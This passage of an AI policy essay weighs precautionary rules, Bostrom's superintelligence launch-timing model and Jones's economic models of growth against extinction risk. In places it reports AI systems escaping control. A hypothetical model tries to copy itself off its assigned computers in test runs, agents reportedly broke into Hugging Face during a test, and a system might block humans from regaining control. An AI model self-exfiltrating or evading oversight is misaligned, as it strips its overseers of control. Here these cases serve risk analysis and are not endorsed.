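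AI arguably meets the first and third of Gardiner's conditions. People dispute the fourth, and the second, that we care little about the gains we give up, is the hardest to meet. In *‘We simply do not know’*, written two decades after his attack on the strong principle, Sunstein objects that removing AI's worst case would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which people care about a great deal. A defender of Gardiner can reply, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it assumes much of what the sceptics deny.

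Sunstein also imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent all it could to remove the first one, it would have nothing left for the others, or for hazards it knew were 90 percent likely. He still thinks maximin makes sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. Where the probability of real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, even if people end up taking too many.

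Maximin is the rule people most often use to defend precaution, but taken literally it can also rule out a precaution that might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink there, and the lake might die anyway. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12. Under maximin, doing nothing is therefore the better choice. The same reasoning would rule out a slowdown in AI, because it might fail, and people would then suffer the catastrophe after having lost the benefits of AI too.

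*Minimax regret* avoids this. A choice's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that situation, and the rule is to pick the choice with the smallest maximum regret. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake, and adding the chemical has a regret of 5 if it wouldn't have, so the rule favours adding it. For AI, it favours a slowdown if the maximum regret from slowing down, the lost benefits, is smaller than the maximum regret from not slowing down. That seems closer to what people mean by the asymmetry argument, and it counts lost benefits, which maximin often ignores. But like maximin, it ignores probability.

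All these rules were made for cases where probabilities are missing, so unreliable estimates can be a reason to apply them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) starts from much the same uncertainty and reaches the opposite conclusion. Tokson, a law professor, says that policymakers have long acted on risks they could only guess at, including climate change and pandemics, and that maximin applies exactly when there is a meaningful but unmeasured chance of catastrophe. He adds that if the state could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, many existing laws would have to be repealed.

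Tokson overstates the evidence a little. He says that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, but the median in the 2023 survey was 5 percent on at least one wording of the question. He is right that being unable to measure the risk doesn't make it small, though it doesn't make it large either. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide what a government should do, and each side adds a default, one favoring liberty and the other safety.

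### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a mathematical reason for choosing safety, using the idea of *ruin* from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing to win it back, so a bet that risks ruin is different from one that only risks a large loss.

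Small risks of ruin also add up. If you take a risk with probability q and survive, you will probably think it reasonable to take it again. After n such risks the chance that you have been ruined is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each risk carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63 percent after 10,000 risks and 99 percent after about 46,000. If each new generation of AI carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 69 generations without one would be about 50 percent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

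The calculation is correct, and it is a useful answer to anyone who defends each new model by saying that its own risk is tiny. But it assumes that the risk doesn't fall. If the first generation carries a 1 percent risk and each later generation carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2 percent, however many generations there are. So the argument shows that developers must keep making AI safer, and quickly, but it doesn't show that they must stop developing it.

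Taleb and colleagues go further and say that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This reasoning is open to Pascal's mugging, and it gives no way to choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin. If stopping AI leaves humanity slightly more exposed to an engineered plague, then stopping and continuing are both infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are small enough to treat as zero, such as the natural shocks that life has survived for 3 billion years, but this covers asteroids and not engineered plagues.

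They also confine the principle to harm that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. They exclude nuclear power, at least on a small scale, because an accident would do local damage and people have studied the risks thoroughly, so they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because crops spread and crossbreed. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date as cases for worst-case thinking, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

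AI could fall on either side of that line. A program that reads scans in one hospital can do only local harm. A model that copies itself between computers without permission is more like the crop, if it can also do irreversible harm once it has spread. On this reading, the rule applies to a fairly small group of frontier systems and not to most uses of AI.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the less you trust a model of the future, the wider the range of outcomes you should allow for, including very bad ones. This may be their most useful point for this debate, because people often take scepticism about a model as a reason to relax. Someone who distrusts every estimate of p(doom) should also distrust the estimate of 0.01 percent.

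### Rules that favour going ahead

In the 2000s the futurist Max More proposed a principle meant as the opposite of precaution. *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, on the grounds that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. Measures should be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. Under a shorter statement of the same title from the Extropy Institute, people must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as well as its direct costs.

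More also ranks threats. The Bet On It blog post *The Proactionary Principle* quotes his rule that proven threats to health come before hypothetical ones, and that people should judge technological risks as they judge natural ones. But according to Econlib (2007), he also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. AI catastrophe is both hypothetical and irreversible, so the first rule lowers its priority and the second raises it. His principle is therefore less permissive than its supporters or critics tend to assume.

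The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a simpler default, which he calls *permissionless innovation*. In his view, people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society should deal with most problems as they appear. The argument is that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so rules written in advance tend to guard against imagined harms and miss the real ones.

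In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the choice as whether to act and fix problems along the way or to anticipate problems and resolve them first. They note that people's preference is likely to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that profit from a technology don't bear all of its harm, so they gain by acting sooner. AI has this problem on a large scale because a few firms would collect the profits, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

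In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, Shapira hosted a debate on this question. Tegmark, a physicist, wanted an agency for AI like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. That is plausible if the company has seen the danger, but less reassuring if it has missed the danger or if the danger arises before release.

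### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend less effort on predicting harm and more on becoming able to absorb it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use a definition of *resilience* as a system's capacity to deal with harm while keeping its essential functions. They divide the measures into four groups and think three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be: strengthening institutions such as the free press, building up technical expertise and research, and adopting specific safeguards such as early-warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

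The fourth group includes open models and wider access to AI for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously, and say governments should be ready to change course.

They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. In their May 2026 essay, they estimate that restrictions can delay proliferation by a few months at most. They also think that relying on a few models creates a single point of failure, as when computer worms in the 2000s spread easily because so many people used Windows. To guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, they prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA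 and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who didn't use AI.

Much of this is sensible even for people who fear extinction, and they could support the first three groups without giving anything up. A few months can also help if defenders use them, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for testing before release. They acknowledge that governments have so far acted on little of their proposal.

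But resilience only helps if people survive the shock. If the fourth premise of the asymmetry argument is true, the first serious failure could be the last, leaving no one to recover. A society that can recover from many cyberattacks may still be unable to regain control of an AI system that prevents it from doing so. Resilience is therefore a good answer to misuse and accidents, but only a partial answer to AI catastrophe.

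### The Collingridge dilemma

Both camps have to decide when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described why this is hard, a problem known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

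An AI law written in 2020 would probably have concentrated on manipulated elections and missed the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users. One written in 2035 may have to deal with hospitals and armies that can't function without AI. Those who favour permissionless innovation stress the difficulty of predicting harms early, while those who favour precaution stress the difficulty of regulating a technology once society depends on it.

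The dilemma is worse if catastrophe is possible, because late action would then be useless rather than expensive. The dilemma also applies to the rules themselves. A regulator can easily adjust a new licensing system, but changing it is harder after ten years, when the system has staff, lobbyists and companies that have built their business around it.

A government can ease the dilemma by learning faster and by keeping its options open. Requirements to report incidents, or to notify the state of large training runs, cost little and give regulators information they lack early on. The staged plan for licences keeps options open, since the stricter stages take effect only as models become more dangerous. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice when models are dangerous enough for the next stage, and several AI incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for days or months.

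### One release, judged by each rule

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can do a month of a skilled biologist's work. In 3 of 1,000 test runs, the model left the computers it had been assigned and tried to copy itself elsewhere. Estimates of the chance that its release would lead to everyone's death range from one in a million to 1 percent. Delaying the release by six months for more tests would halve that chance, but 100,000 people would die because new medicines would arrive later.

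| Rule | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting future lives | Hold | Even at one in a million, the hold is worth 500 years of delay |
| Expected value, counting only people alive today | Depends on the estimate | The hold saves more lives than it costs if the chance is above one in 40,000 |
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Permits a hold | The lack of proof is no excuse, but the hold must be worth its cost |
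| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Hold until the company shows that the model is safe | The company bears the burden of proof |
| Gardiner's maximin | Unclear | A hold leaves the worst case possible, and never releasing the model gives up gains people value |
| The ruin argument | Do not release | Halving a risk of ruin does not remove it |
| Proactionary principle | Probably release, with safeguards | Disease is a proven threat and catastrophe a hypothetical one |
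| Permissionless innovation | Release | Three odd runs are not a compelling case |
| Resilience | Probably release in stages, to defenders first | Society gets time to prepare |

Sunstein would add that strong precaution also forbids the hold, because of the 100,000 deaths.

Different evidence would change some of these verdicts. If the model had tried to escape in a third of the runs, and outside testers had confirmed it, that would have been the compelling case Thierer asks for, and More's principle would probably support a hold too. If the model had never tried, the weak principle would give little reason to wait, but the ruin argument would still be a reason to wait, because a thousand clean runs can't rule out a risk of one in a million. The verdicts differ most when the evidence is thin, which is also when governments most want a rule.

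Whether the company can act first and fix problems later also depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it can switch off access the day something goes wrong, but once it publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

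## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

"Astronomical Waste" left people who care mainly about those alive today with a hard choice between dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate when people now alive should want superintelligence to be launched, counting only the years of life they can expect.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a heart patient's risky operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will probably be dead within months. The operation could kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying in the meantime. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will die, mostly within a few decades. He prefers this comparison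 to the one often made by people who warn of catastrophe, Russian roulette, which a healthy person can simply refuse to play.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It shows what would be best if only these years of life mattered and someone could choose the launch date, but neither is true.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the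 probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk of death, the average is 140 years, still more than 40. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. To find the best delay, Bostrom uses *hazard rates*. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Before the launch, the hazard rate of death is m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch it is m1 = 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p0, and safety research reduces this risk at a steady rate r. If people launch after t years, they can expect to live for

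E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

The first part is the years they can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the logarithm is not positive, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105. If p0 is 50 percent, the expression in brackets is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.987, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If p0 is 20 percent, the expression is 1.07 and the best delay is about 8 months. If p0 is 5 percent, the expression is 0.27 and its logarithm is negative, so the best choice is to launch at once.

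The formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that level is about 19 percent. Waiting another year would then make the launch about two percentage points safer. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting is also about two percentage points.

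| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if p0 is 5% | If 20% | If 50% | If 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The delays are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from the formula. (His full table has at least one wrong entry. For a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, it repeats the figure of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

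Bostrom points out that most of the delays are modest, but a short delay doesn't mean the launch is safe. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately and accept a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, because most people alive today would be dead before the odds improved much.

The constant death rate also makes the delays too short. A rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it greatly overstates deaths in the first years, because most people die old. About 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8 percent of the 8 billion alive. Using that rate for m0 and changing nothing else raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 when p0 is 50 percent, and from 8 months to about 11 years when p0 is 20 percent. When p0 is 5 percent, launching at once is still best. The true delays are probably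 somewhat shorter than 20 and 11 years, since people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

### Discounting, better lives and dislike of risk

If people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure, the most quoted in the debate about the paper, therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one in the near future.

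Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time. In this table the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay if p0 is 5% | If 20% | If 50% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
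| People dislike risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50 percent risk should still wait about 3.6 years, because waiting makes them more likely to reach it.

Dislike of risk is a reason to wait. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom therefore makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a lifespan then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin flip. But this degree of risk aversion doesn't make people very cautious. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to 20.6 percent.

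The best date also differs from person to person. In the basic model with a 50 percent risk, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom concludes that governments should favour a somewhat earlier date if they give extra weight to the worst off.

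Bostrom rejects one view that would favour a much later launch, which is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He argues that old age is bad now mostly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which he assumes superintelligence could cure. Even today's old people tend to value the time they have left. In a 1998 study he cites by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

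### A short pause once the system exists

So far the model has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had built a system that they could launch, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it for safety work. Later they would run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, such a system exists today, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

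The first 1.3 years of a pause remove nearly half the risk, while the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. It is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

This can also be a reason to speed up beforehand. Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work before the system exists reduces that risk by 10 percent a year. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan in one scenario would be to build it, pause for about four years, and then launch. They would launch 11 months earlier than if they took five years to build it and didn't pause. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei makes a similar case for slowing down now rather than in 2023.

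The case for speeding up depends on how large the sudden gain in safety would be, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a far more capable system might escape while people were studying it. The pause would then carry some of the risk it was meant to reduce, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

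The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous life is in the meantime. More people would die during the pause if, for example, weaker AI helped people make biological weapons, and fewer would if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. In the scenario above, with a risk that started at 50 percent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system existed. It would grow to nearly 15 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5 percent rather than 3.

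Nobody will know p0 exactly, so Bostrom also models safety tests. In this version, p0 is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If developers ran a test at the start, a pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20, and a failure would raise it to about 80.

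With tests, the best launch date depends on the results, and developers should launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Testing never raises overall value by more than about 4 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and crude. The tests help only if developers are willing to wait after a failure.

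### Future generations

The model treats the end of humanity as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. For people who care only about humanity's long-run survival, the downside of waiting is instead the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that chance against the risk from deploying AGI.

If the other dangers carry the earlier risk of 0.1 percent a year and a successful superintelligence would remove them completely, m0 is 0.001 and m1 is zero. Assuming again that the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula gives a delay of about 38 years when p0 is 50 percent, 29 years when it is 20 percent and 16 years when it is 5 percent. In each case, people should launch once the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational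 gamble even for humanity as a whole, and warned that selfish people would accept a larger risk.

Even slight concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. In the basic model with an initial 50 percent risk of extinction, waiting 9.4 years gives people alive today an average of about 910 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent. More of them would die before the launch, but the average gain would still be about 820 years.

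One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Another replied that most people don't seem to care much about the distant future. People are having fewer children, politics is mostly about the living, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This is some evidence that caring equally about all future people is unusual, but it doesn't show that people give the future no weight, which the basic model assumes.

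Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth working out. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the 9.4 years reflect only one part of such a view and could change once the other parts are considered.

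### Other things people value

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that many people alive today want more than extra years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so these may roughly cancel out. He accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done. He also says that most people already don't understand the technology around them, and that AI could explain it.

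In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the model's risks. He imagines asking someone what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question absurd rather than answer 20 percent, or even 1 percent.

People might refuse a 10 percent risk of immediate death in return for a 90 percent chance of 1,400 more years. Anyone who refuses and cares only about their own lifespan must think 1,400 more years are at most 1.11 times as valuable as 40. Under Bostrom's allowance for risk, the 1,400 years are about 14 times as valuable. So people who refuse either dislike this kind of risk far more than he assumes, care about things other than their own lifespan, or don't believe they would get the 1,400 years.

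### Consent

A heart patient chooses whether to risk his own life in an operation, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who had refused the risk. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch.

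Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He said a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. Likewise, people can study the consequences of a launch date without settling who should choose it. He added that the processes that decide the date will probably not be the most legitimate ones anyway.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the objection to acting on it. A supporter of an early launch could say that the dying haven't consented to a delay either, but doctors need consent to operate, not to hold back an operation that isn't ready. Delaying without consent is closer to launching without it if a safe system exists and a government keeps it from patients. Häggström's majority also wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the young and healthy could outvote the dying, or a hopeful majority could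 risk the lives of everyone else.

Häggström also calls the limit to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. Bostrom's disclaimer about policy is clear, and critics should not quote the 97 percent as his recommendation. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that he is considering only existing people, and a reader who remembers the analogy could easily forget that limit.

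### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

Bostrom notes that p can also mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch, so by this arithmetic the launch would be an improvement. Almost everyone would call it monstrous. Yet it seems better in one way than a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because some people would be certain to survive and carry on.

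Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It doesn't account for how the years of life are distributed among people. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

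The reply is fair about the 97 percent, but the objection still applies to the later models. In one of them, which includes risk aversion and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 21 percent. The expected number of deaths is then the same as if one person in five were certain to die. Someone who thinks no benefit to the survivors could justify those certain deaths needs a reason other than life expectancy to accept the gamble, such as the fact that nobody would be singled out to die.

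### How much the assumed benefits matter

The 1,400 years look like the weakest assumption, since no one knows whether superintelligence could cure ageing or whether everyone would get the cure. But changing this figure affects the results less than one might expect. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years after a successful launch and the rest got the ordinary 40, the average would be 176 years, and at any risk below 77 percent an immediate launch would still be better than never launching. With the risk starting at 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to 11.5. If success instead gave everyone a million years, the best delay would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

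If a successful launch only raised average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be about 20 years. People who expect AI to improve medicine but not cure ageing should favour a much longer delay than Bostrom's main results suggest.

Failure may also be better or worse than the model assumes. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of building one. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The model leaves out this possibility, which would be a reason to wait longer.

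The best time to launch also depends on what would happen without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, or AI too limited to take over, could greatly slow ageing, people could wait decades and still be alive for a safer launch. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. People could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face over 10 years. He works out what such a breakthrough would change but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

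## Economic models of growth against survival

Bostrom's model is mainly about years of life, while several economists have asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. Their answers range from one in three to almost zero, and much of the difference comes from how much they think a rich person gains from becoming richer.

### Forty years of growth for a one-in-three risk

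*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), models a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, about five times as fast as in the United States over the past 150 years, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. When the planner switches the AI off, the danger ends and people keep the living standard they have reached. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

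To compare money with survival, Jones values the life of an American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. An extra year of AI brings people a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times their annual consumption, which is equivalent to losing 6 percent of that consumption. The extra year also raises their consumption by 10 percent, so it is worth having.

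As people get richer, however, life becomes more valuable to them compared with extra money. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should stop when

v = g/δ

With these numbers, that means stopping when v has risen from 6 to 10. How rich people are by then depends on the *curvature of utility*, which is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. (Utility is the economists' word for how well off someone is.)

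| Curvature | Years of AI at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | None |

With a curvature of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $10 million to $20 million. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so further doublings soon add little. The next table shows the value of a year of life under Jones's assumptions, on a scale where death is 0 and a year of an average American's life today is 100.

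| Consumption | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice today's | 112 | 108 | 106 |
| 55 times today's | 167 | 116 | 108 |
| Infinite | No limit | 117 | 108 |

If the curvature of utility is 2, even infinite wealth makes life only 17 percent better, so nobody should risk much for it. With a curvature of 1, becoming 55 times richer makes life 67 percent better, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to get it. After accounting for that risk, the average gain is about 12 percent.

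The result also depends on the yearly risk being 1 percent. At 2 percent, the risk from an extra year of AI is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature. The threshold is about 1.7 percent a year, and no existing estimate is precise enough to establish whether the actual risk is above or below it.

Poorer people should be willing to take more risk. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. Most people in the world consume even less. A level of caution that suits Americans may therefore be too high for most people, but everyone would face the same risk.

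Economists disagree about the right curvature. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because he finds one implication of logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) unappealing. If AI could make everyone infinitely rich at once, a planner with that utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction. In slides on Jones's later work, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counters that studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise suggest a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8 (Lashkari, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*).

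When curvature is below 1, the planner in Jones's model accepts extreme risks. With a curvature of 0.8 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner would never switch the AI off, and extinction would be almost certain. But the studies compare people with ordinary differences in income, so they can't show how much anyone would gain from being 55 times richer. A result this absurd is a better reason to distrust the formula at such incomes than to accept the risk.

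### If AI also lowers death rates

In a second model by Jones, AI can save lives as well as make people richer. The planner now chooses between using AI and never using it, and all the risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
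|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate makes a large risk acceptable. This is because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. Jones points out that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change people's chance of being alive.

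The model discounts future years by 1 percent a year, and the chance of dying adds another 1 percent. If AI halves the death rate, the total discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything. If AI prevented only 1 percent of deaths, the same calculation would justify a risk of about 0.5 percent. So the large figures in the table depend on AI transforming medicine, as Bostrom's do.

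Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can make a larger risk acceptable. In one example, people who count all generations equally should accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double human lifespans, because every later generation would live twice as long. In "Astronomical Waste", concern for future people instead favours caution. The results differ because Jones's calculations compare having AI with never having it, and leave out the option of waiting. If a safer AI were available in 20 years, taking a 50 percent risk now would be foolish, since nearly all of those later generations would still get their longer lives if people waited. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen.

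### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to cut back economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be justified. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount for Covid. In earlier work with two colleagues, he estimated that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28 percent of GDP.

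If s is the share of income that people should spend on safety, then

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1 percent more on reducing it. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious value for η. If δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

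In the baseline of Jones's fuller model, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
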